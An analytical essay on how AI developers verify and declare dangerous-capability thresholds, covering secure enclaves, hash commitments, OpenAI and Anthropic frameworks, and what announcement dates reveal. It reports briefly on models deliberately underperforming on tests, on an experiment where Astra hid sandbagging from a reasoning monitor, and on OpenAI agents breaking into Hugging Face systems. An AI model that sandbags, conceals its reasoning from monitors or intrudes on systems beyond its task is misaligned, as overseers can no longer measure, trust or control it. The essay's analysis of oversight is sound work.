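2. The developer and the auditor each check that statement. The developer then uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test.
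3. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall result.
4. The chip signs a record that links the result to the hashes of the model and the test, and the enclave publishes the record in a public log.

Neither side sees the other's secret. That makes it harder for the developer to train its model on the questions.

If the enclave reports only pass or fail, developers of strong models also can't undermine a low pass mark by publishing their exact scores on that test. They could still use a different test to show how far ahead they are.

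Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud service. The enclave couldn't use a graphics chip and had little memory, so they compressed the model. The last column of the table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
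| Enclave, compressed model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Same number of ordinary cores, compressed model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics chip, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave costs 48 times as much as the graphics chip, mostly because ordinary processors run language models slowly. Schnabl and colleagues expect that secure graphics chips could cut that multiple to about five. When they wrote, such chips couldn't work together securely, which limited the size of the model.

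Compressing a model can turn a pass into a failure. With a pass mark of 55%, the original would pass but the compressed model would fail. So a pass by a compressed model is good evidence that the original would pass too, but a failure isn't good evidence that the original would fail.

Everyone also has to trust the company that made the hardware, in this case Amazon. A Chinese agency is unlikely to accept Amazon's signature on a claim about an American model. Running the audit on several companies' hardware would let each side choose which signature to believe. But the model would then be in several enclaves, and a flaw in any one of them could leak it. Researchers have already found several ways to attack such hardware. Warhead inspections involve a similar tradeoff, because each extra device reassures the inspector but gives the host another possible leak to worry about.

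### Fixing the evidence now and revealing it later

A developer can also delay the proof by using a *hash commitment*. The developer publishes a hash of a document today and the document itself later, once it no longer needs to be secret. Anyone can then compute the document's hash and check that it matches the published one. With a good hash function, nobody can work out the document from its hash or find a second document with the same hash.

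Short secrets need extra protection. If a developer published the hash of the number 73, a rival could hash every number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. Adding a long random string to the number before hashing it prevents this.

A developer could also use a hash to fix its pass mark before a test. If the subject of the test isn't sensitive, the developer can publish the pass mark instead. A hash is more useful when naming the subject would draw attention to a new danger. Either way, outsiders have to know how many pass marks the developer has fixed. Otherwise, it could publish separate hashes for marks of 20, 40, 60 and 80, wait for its score, and reveal only the most flattering mark.

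Anthropic used hash commitments when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead gives 15 hashes of hidden documents about attacks on web browsers, operating systems, a phone's lock screen and other software.

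Carlini and colleagues promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. A July 17 copy of their post still showed only the hashes, which the deadline allowed for any flaw reported since early March. Until a document is public, its hash proves almost nothing, since, as they note, the files "could be empty".

Anthropic has since built a much larger system. Its vulnerability dashboard listed 7,349 hashes as of November 2 (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hashed document describes one finding, including the software affected, the location of the flaw and how to reproduce it.

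The list reveals each finding in stages. At first it shows only the hash and a date. Once Anthropic has reported the flaw, the list adds a severity rating of critical, high, medium or low. It names the software and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. In the middle stage, readers therefore see a severity band, and they can later use the hash to check that the evidence hasn't changed.

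Anthropic says it never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding, so outsiders can count the claims it has dropped. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 245 withdrawn findings when the list had 2,736 entries, more than the 202 Anthropic had marked as fixed.

The dates are less reliable. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date of the hash. Garrity adds that Anthropic had updated the list only twice by September, both times in bulk. An outsider can be sure only that a document existed by the day its hash became public.

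Hashes also can't show whether the ratings are right. According to the dashboard, outside security firms hired by Anthropic gave the same severity rating as Claude to 88% of the 1,868 findings they rated, but they agreed with only 170 of its 302 "critical" ratings. Garrity found a bigger gap between Claude and the software's maintainers. Among findings both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

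A collection of successes doesn't reveal how often the model was wrong, either. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) called Anthropic's April evidence a "highlight reel" and pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how often the model had flagged sound code. The dashboard later showed that outside firms had confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only a fraction of the almost 38,000 the model had produced.

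Hashes and zero-knowledge proofs also rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Still, a rival now has a new reason to doubt a developer's proof, because a developer that really is far ahead in AI may know of flaws in the proof system that the rival doesn't.

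### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a perfect proof covers only one model's score on one test. South and colleagues warn that a developer could train a model to do well on a particular test and then prove the result honestly. Suppose a model can answer 40% of a certain kind of question but has memorised the answers to half of a public test. It would score 70% on that test, and the proof would be valid. A secret test in an enclave makes this harder, but the rival still has to believe that the auditor's questions measure the capability that matters.

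The tests whose results are easiest to prove tend to be the least relevant to dangerous capabilities. A one-token answer needs one proof. South and colleagues note that if a model writes a program, the developer has to prove every token in the right order and also prove what the program does when it runs. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold concerns long attacks on real systems. A model that wrote a million tokens during one attack would need more than six days at the speed of Schnabl and colleagues' enclave.

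Results also depend on how hard the developer tries. In Carlini and colleagues' search for flaws in the operating system OpenBSD, the model's roughly one thousand attempts cost just under $20,000 in total. The attempt that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which attempt that would be. A test that allowed a single attempt would probably have missed the flaw. A developer that wanted its model to look weak could allow few attempts, withhold useful tools or train it to fail. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately underperform in tests.

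A verified score therefore gives only a lower bound on a developer's capabilities. It can support the claim "above 60", which helps a developer deter a rival, but reassuring a rival would require proving "below 60", which the score can't do. Human auditors inside the company could look for signs that the developer was holding back on the test, but the rival would then have to trust the auditors.

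A proof about one set of weights also can't rule out a stronger model on another server. Warhead inspectors have the same problem, because even if every object they are shown gets a green light, they don't know how many others exist.

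## Threshold declarations by frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers write their own thresholds, test their own models, decide what the results mean and choose how much of the evidence to publish. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, in September 2023, and 11 others have followed. Developers don't yet back their threshold declarations with cryptographic proofs or sealed hardware. What a rival learns from a declaration therefore depends on how the company worded the threshold and what else it published.

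### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. "High" capabilities significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. "Critical" capabilities bring a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat.

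The table paraphrases the cybersecurity definitions. A model reaches a level if it meets either of the conditions in that column.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | Plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a goal |
| Flaws | Automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and exploits them without human help |

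Two thresholds create three bands. Earlier versions of the framework also had "low" and "medium" levels, but OpenAI dropped them in April 2025 because they did not affect its decisions. A harmless model and one just below High now get the same report. The High band is also wide: GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and the model OpenAI deployed in February were both labelled High for cybersecurity, so the label did not show any progress between them.

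The definitions leave room for judgement, since OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many". Reaching a preset score on automated tests suggests a model may have crossed a threshold, but the final decision reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A group of OpenAI leaders reviews the results and recommends safeguards, which top management can approve or reject.

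### What OpenAI published about Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days after the Critical designation and contains most of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Like a pass mark, a perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds the level tested. OpenAI also suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that.

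OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the software much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while writing far less text. It also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws, which is closer to what the Critical definition requires than exploiting known ones.

The security company Irregular ran its own tests, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a large improvement on real systems. The table compares the two models on four of these tests.

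| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing programs without their source code, four attempts allowed | OpenAI | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking software of the kinds OpenAI uses internally | OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attacks with many steps, solved at least once | Irregular | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

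OpenAI's experts also gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system to attack, and offered it no ideas. Astra produced a working browser attack after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

It is debatable whether this evidence meets the definition. OpenAI's expert tests covered only two kinds of target. In Irregular's tests, Astra exploited unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it did not successfully attack a fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", or OpenAI may have chosen the higher label out of caution. A rival that knew only the "Critical" label and took the definition literally could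 overestimate Astra's capabilities.

OpenAI withheld the names of the products, their exact configurations and how the exploits worked, because the systems might still be unpatched. It also withheld detailed scenarios for biological attacks and its full report on Astra's safeguards. These omissions protect other people's computers and public safety, but they do little to hide how strong Astra is. A rival laboratory can run several of the same public benchmarks on its own model and compare the results.

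In biology, readers can see how far Astra is from the next threshold. OpenAI labels it High but also published its results on four tests for Critical capability. On one, which involves predicting how well altered virus shells will package, Astra scored 0.528 against a provisional threshold of 0.600. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529, so rivals also learn that OpenAI made no progress on this test. OpenAI published no such number for Critical capability in cybersecurity, and outsiders can't calculate how far Astra exceeded that threshold.

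A threshold label published without scores can hide large differences in capability between models. OpenAI reports that Astra is below High in AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Yet Astra scored 78% on a test of 41 real problems from OpenAI's research that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Someone told only that Astra is below High couldn't distinguish it from a model that solved none of these problems.

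### From Anthropic's safety levels to its risk reports

Anthropic's original scale consisted of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). At first an ASL could describe either a model or its safeguards, but from October 2024 it described only the safeguards. Level 2 includes defences against opportunistic theft of a model, while level 3 is meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The company's rules required these protections if a model had reached certain thresholds, or if the company hadn't yet shown that the model was far enough below them. Anthropic relied on the second condition, writing that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the protections. A rival could therefore learn from the ASL-3 label what Anthropic was guarding against, but got only a hint of what the model could do. According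 to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing the protections before it had a model that might need them, which made it easier to apply them as a precaution.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has four thresholds:

- The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic calls this CB-1.
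- The model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. Anthropic calls this CB-2.
- People rely on the model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results.
- The model can fully automate the work of top research teams or dramatically speed it up.

Anthropic still uses ASLs for its current safeguards, but no longer uses them to set requirements for future models.

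None of the four thresholds concerns cyberattacks. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, but the policy didn't require this, as hugobowne's *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)* notes in a summary of the model's documentation. Outsiders read about particular attacks and saw the hashes of others, but they had no label showing how the model compared with a stated level.

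Anthropic reports weapons capabilities as a band. It judged that Mythos 5 had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and judged the same of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Someone who read only the labels would see no change between the two models. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and concluded that Anthropic's judgement rested mostly on tests in which people worked with the model and found its strategic thinking, ideas and technical guidance inadequate. A rival would find such evidence harder to check than a benchmark score.

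Anthropic has become less certain in its reports about whether its models cross its threshold for automated research. In February, Anthropic (2026) stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it wanted. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed a model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. It was less confident in the August assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

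Anthropic now publishes these risk reports every three to six months. Each one assigns risks to broad bands but also contains far more detail. The August report raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and most news coverage focused on that change. The report also disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered contractors' chats for 11 months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that this disclosure was more serious, and readers who looked only at the rating would have missed it.

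### Google DeepMind and developers that declare little

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model at such a level could cause severe harm unless the developer adds protections. The company runs early-warning tests, which are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, it stated that Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered the alert for a cybersecurity level without reaching that level. A rival learns more from this than from a plain "below", because it places the model in a band just under the threshold.

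Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed its definitions in September 2025 to single out the threats that need the strictest controls. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some fields. If it reports which of these levels each model has reached, readers will have a finer scale.

Other developers declare much less. A company can publish thresholds and never announce that it has crossed one. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which make leading Chinese models, were not among the 12 companies with frameworks. A rival can't tell whether such a developer has tested for dangerous capabilities without disclosing it or has never tested for them. But these companies have released the weights of many of their models, so outsiders can run the tests themselves.

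### What "cannot rule out" conveys

When OpenAI first warned about Astra in August 2026, it said only that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. Anthropic had given a similar explanation for its decision on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, saying it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability. Suppose also that a cautious developer says it "cannot rule out" the capability for 95% of models that have it and 30% of those that don't. Of 1,000 models, 200 have the capability, and the developer issues the statement for 190 of them and for 240 of the other 800. After seeing the statement, the rival should raise its estimate from 20% to 190 out of 430, or about 44%.

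A strict confirmation is more convincing. If the developer confirms the capability in 80% of the models that have it and in only 2% of those that don't, the probability that a confirmed model has the capability is 91%.

| Statement | Made about capable models | Made about other models | Posterior if made | Posterior if not made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cannot rule out" | 95% | 30% | 44% | 2% |
| Strict confirmation | 80% | 2% | 91% | 5% |

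If a cautious developer says it "cannot rule out" a capability, a rival should put the odds that the developer has it close to even. If the developer says it has ruled the capability out, the rival can be almost certain that the developer lacks it. A developer should therefore use a cautious rule to reassure a rival and a strict one to deter it.

The rival also learns from whether the developer later confirms the capability. Suppose the developer applies the strict test to all 430 models it couldn't clear, and every model that passes the strict test is among them. It confirms the capability in 176. Only 30 of the remaining 254 have the capability, so a rival that hears no confirmation should lower its estimate to 12%, below its initial estimate.

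That inference works only if the developer runs the strict test. OpenAI did, and confirmed Critical capability in Astra. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic called its decision on Opus 4 "precautionary and provisional". Once the stronger safeguards were in place, Anthropic had less reason to settle the question. If a rival knows the developer has stopped testing, the rival should keep its estimate at 44%.

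The signal also weakens as tests become too easy. If a developer can't rule out the capability in 60% of the models that lack it, the probability that a model has the capability after a warning is only 28%. Anthropic's growing difficulty in ruling out automated research suggests that tests are becoming too easy in at least one field.

Sometimes the uncertainty comes from a developer's own safety training. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions, and experts' most common answers are right on 80% of them. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63%, but it declined to answer many of the others fully. To avoid underestimating the model, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts all those responses as correct, which gives 54, or 90%. Astra is below that 80% threshold by the first score and above it by the second. This was one of four tests behind what OpenAI describes as a precautionary decision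 to treat Astra as High in biology.

Ruling out a capability may also become less reliable if models can hide what they can do. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and conceal that it was doing so. A monitor that read only Astra's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried this on its own. The experiment doesn't show whether Astra hides its abilities unprompted.

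### Motives to overstate and understate

A developer may overstate a danger because the warning also advertises its model. OpenAI's chief executive accused Anthropic of this over Mythos Preview, and the accusation gained some support when the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released to the public. According to Slashdot's *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests* (2026), the two models performed similarly on the institute's cyber tests. This suggests that the capability was less exclusive than the restricted release of Mythos Preview implied, since OpenAI had rated its models before Astra no higher than High. It doesn't mean that Anthropic exaggerated what its model could do.

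Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold can also bring delays and restrictions, which gives developers a reason to understate its capabilities. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting further development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. As evidence about Astra accumulated, OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that evidence and a separate incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI also added monitoring to every use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reports that OpenAI expected the limits to block some of its customers' legitimate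 security work.

Anthropic's policy gives a leading developer another reason to understate its capabilities or its lead. If Anthropic has a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it has committed to delaying development and deployment for as long as it needs to make a strong case that the risk is contained. The commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic could therefore lose some of its lead by admitting that it meets both conditions.

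The appeal of publicity mainly makes declarations less believable. Suppose that, under the strict confirmation in the table, it leads developers to declare 10% of the models that lack the capability instead of 2%. The probability that a declared model has the capability then falls from 91% to 67%. The cost of safeguards mainly makes silence less reassuring. If it leads developers to declare only 40% of capable models instead of 80%, and the rate of false declarations stays at 2%, the probability that an undeclared model has the capability rises from 5% to 13%. The probability for a declared model is still 83%.

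A developer can make its declaration more credible by accepting losses, but some losses are more persuasive than others. A delay hurts any developer with customers waiting. Restricting access to advanced hacking functions is weaker evidence, because a developer whose model lacked them would lose nothing. In Astra's case, OpenAI's early release and Irregular's tests are better evidence because they gave outsiders a chance to contradict the label.

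### Developers that redraw their own thresholds

A developer that writes its own thresholds can also change them. In the April 2025 revision of its safety framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described this as a decision to no longer treat mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion doesn't meet its definition of severe harm and that it handles the problem through other rules. OpenAI now has no persuasion threshold for its models to cross, however persuasive they are.

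Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. In 2024, it turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help into a checkpoint that only prompts more testing. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. The 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI concludes that, on balance, being honest about these constraints is better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow.

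Moving a threshold can hide progress. Suppose a developer has a threshold of 70 on the 0-to-100 scale and a model at 65. If it raises the threshold to 80 before announcing a new model at 75, both models get the label "below", and a rival that misses the change sees no progress. A rival that notices may conclude that the developer raised the threshold because it was about to cross the old one.

A developer can reveal information by changing a definition, even when it has an innocent reason for the change. Anthropic revised its automated research threshold in April and July 2026. The July revision specified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. A rival can infer from this that people at Anthropic thought the case worth settling, though the change doesn't prove that Anthropic's models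 were having such an effect.

OpenAI can also change what a label requires without changing the label's definition. If a competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first conclude that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it has promised to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The same label would then require less of OpenAI, so applying it would be weaker evidence that OpenAI believed its own warning.

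### Who checks the declarations

Outsiders have begun to check these judgements. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. It gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, some non-public material behind the report. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. METR assessed the argument but did not measure the model's capability itself, so its review doesn't show that the risk was high. But its willingness to disagree in public makes its future approval more credible.

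Independent evaluators have since gained deeper access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

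These assessors can make a declaration more believable, but the companies still decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make that decision. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that readers would need to judge the conclusion. An oversight trust can also request a review. The reviewers see almost everything and comment on whether the redactions are justified.

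Outside auditors may soon work at more companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may have to start without them.

### How much detail the law requires

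Governments have built rules on the companies' own frameworks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The table compares these with the American framework for testing models' hacking abilities.

| Rule | What the public gets | What officials get |
|---|---|---|
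| California's SB 53 | The developer's framework, and a summary of the risk assessments and results for each new frontier model | Regular summaries of risks from models used internally, and reports of serious safety incidents |
| EU code of practice | Summaries, where these are needed to assess or reduce risks | The full framework and a detailed report on each model |
| US cyber-testing framework | Nothing that developers must publish | Tests of models whose developers volunteer |

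SB 53's main disclosure duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. These developers must explain how they define and assess their thresholds, but the law doesn't set the thresholds or require exact scores. They may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days, which makes it harder to change a threshold quietly.

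The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer therefore risks a penalty for a false threshold declaration, but the maximum is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with what a long delay could cost a leading developer. The rule is also hard to apply to a "holistic judgment", because a prosecutor would have to show that no reasonable developer could have reached it.

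The EU code requires more detail, but most of it goes to the EU's AI Office, not the public. A developer that signs the code must divide each major risk into tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. Its report on each model must explain the test results and include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials can then check the developer's coarse public statement against much more detailed evidence. A rival state would see only the public statement unless it stole the rest from the regulator.

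The American framework is the least demanding. An executive order of June 2, 2026 called for it, and the White House finished it by August. The tests are meant to measure models' capabilities before release, but no developer has to take part (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). A developer that expects an inconvenient result can decline, so a rival can't be sure whether a missing result means that the model is dangerous or that the company was unwilling to take part.

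## What the dates of successive announcements give away

Successive threshold announcements narrow down a developer's level, and their dates narrow down its pace. Suppose a developer announces "above 40" on January 1 and "above 60" on July 1. A rival that assumes steady progress would estimate a pace of 20 points every six months. On October 1, it would estimate the developer's score at 70, even though the developer has announced nothing since "above 60" in July.

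### OpenAI's cybersecurity sequence

OpenAI has announced enough about its models' hacking abilities for a rival to try the same calculation.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High, but models should cross it "in the near future" |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cannot rule out High, so applies High safeguards |
| August 7, 2026 | Astra | Cannot rule out Critical |
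| September 1, 2026 | Astra | Critical |

The February and August announcements are 183 days apart, or six months. The February and September announcements are 208 days apart, but the shorter figure is fairer because it compares two cases of "cannot rule out". According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no "definitive evidence" in February that the model reached High. If OpenAI became sure about High only later, the gap between that confirmation and the one in September is shorter than 208 days.

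A rival could easily pick the wrong starting point. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", which sounds like confirmation that the model reached that level.

A rival that tests its own models against the same definitions can also estimate how far behind it is. If May 5 was the first date on which it couldn't rule out High, it was three months behind OpenAI at that threshold. If it reaches the same point for Critical on November 7, it has matched OpenAI's pace and is still three months behind. If it gets there on January 7, the gap has grown to five months. OpenAI can't make this calculation unless the rival publishes its own dates.

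### How much one interval proves

The sequence contains only one interval between different thresholds, because the August and September announcements both concern the Critical threshold. How much a reader can infer from that interval depends on how regular progress is.

At one extreme, waiting times are *memoryless*, which means that the chance of crossing the next threshold in the coming month is the same however long the developer has been working towards it. A single six-month wait then gives a 95% range for the average wait of about 1.6 to 237 months. If the average were 237 months, there would be a 2.5% chance of waiting six months or less, and if it were 1.6 months, there would be a 2.5% chance of waiting six months or more. Three six-month intervals narrow the range to about 2.5 to 29 months, and even ten, which would take five years, leave a range of about 3.5 to 12.5 months.

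At the other extreme, capability rises steadily, the thresholds are evenly spaced, and only the dates are uncertain. If each announcement is typically three weeks off the true crossing date, one six-month interval gives a 95% range of about 4 to 8 months for the average time between crossings. Three such intervals narrow the range to about 5.3 to 6.7 months, because errors in the middle dates cancel out.

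OpenAI's record fits steady progress better than thresholds being crossed at random times. In November 2025, OpenAI expected its models to cross the High threshold soon, and it repeated the forecast for GPT-5.2-Codex. By early February, it could no longer rule out that a model had crossed it. Such a forecast would be hard to make if crossings came at random, though one success doesn't prove much.

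Anthropic's progress has been less steady. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" in hacking ability and general gains above the earlier trend. Anthropic also calls the search for acceleration in performance trends "highly noisy and backward-looking", even though it can see all of its own results. A rival that has only a few announcement dates should expect to detect acceleration less reliably than Anthropic can.

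### What blurs the reading

The main thing a rival doesn't know is how far apart the thresholds are. OpenAI defines its High and Critical thresholds in words, so the distance between them can't be measured. If OpenAI takes a year to reach the next threshold, a rival can't tell whether OpenAI slowed down or the threshold was farther away.

A small improvement can also move a model over a threshold. OpenAI required a model to pass three tests before considering it for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex only matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the first, a set of professional hacking puzzles. On the second, which measures how consistently a model exploits flaws in web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough, so a gain of a few points may have helped determine when OpenAI first announced a High rating.

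Developers also vary in how long they wait before announcing. OpenAI published its August warning the day after it concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical. Anthropic started using Mythos Preview internally on February 24 and announced it six weeks later, on April 7. If a developer always waited six weeks, a rival would measure its pace correctly but underestimate its lead by six weeks. If the wait varied between a day and six weeks, the time between two announcements could be almost six weeks longer or shorter than the time between the advances themselves.

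Even the developer may not know when it crossed a threshold, because it tests only some versions of its models. The November and February tests show that OpenAI's models became possible candidates for High at some point between the two. If that happened just after the November test, the interval before the August warning was eight or nine months instead of six. A developer can also delay discovering a crossing by postponing the test. *Dynamic Information Acquisition and Optimal Disclosure Frequency* (Lee and Marinovic, 2023) models a manager who decides both how much to spend on gathering information and when to disclose it.

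A pause for safety work can look like slower progress. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. Because OpenAI published this, a rival can allow for the pause when interpreting the time between announcements. But the restart date may help the rival more than any label does, because it marks the start of work on a future model.

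Intervals between announcements can become impossible to compare when the definitions change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August because its models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. By the time it tested Astra, OpenAI had also retired the hacking puzzles and the web-application test it had used for High, because they had become too easy to tell models apart. The rules may therefore change partway through the next interval.

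A new threshold can also make an old capability look recent. Anthropic revised its sabotage threshold in February 2026, and Mythos Preview was the first model it assessed under the new policy. Anthropic believed that several of its earlier models would also have met the revised threshold, so a rival that dated the crossing from the Mythos Preview assessment would have placed it several models too late.

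Sometimes an accident leads a developer to disclose a capability at a time it didn't choose. When OpenAI explained the Hugging Face break-in, it disclosed that one of the models involved was unreleased and more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was not Astra. Rivals therefore knew, before OpenAI announced anything about Critical, that it had a model stronger than its public ones.

### Choosing when to announce

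A developer may time its announcements to suit its audience, so the dates can reflect its strategy as well as its progress. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) studies a firm that can publish its information before or after related public news. As in Dye's model, investors can't tell whether a silent firm has anything to report.

Suppose investors value a silent developer at 50, and public news about the industry will soon raise that figure to 65 or lower it to 35, with equal odds. One developer can publish now and be valued at 55 from then on. If it waits, investors value it at 50 until the news arrives. After good news it stays silent and is valued at 65, and after bad news it publishes and is valued at 55, so its average value after the news is 60.

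By waiting, the developer is 5 points worse off before the news and 5 points better off afterwards. If it cares equally about each of the next 12 months, it should wait whenever the news is due within six months. Acharya calls such a period of silence an "information blackout". A firm can't undo publication, so if it publishes early it gives up the chance that good news would have raised its value further.

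The model therefore predicts that bad public news will trigger a cluster of announcements and that good news will slow them down. When several developers announce in the same week, their dates may show when outside news arrived rather than when each crossed a threshold. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic announced that its models had also breached real systems during tests. This order fits the model, but Anthropic may simply have looked for such cases after hearing about OpenAI's.

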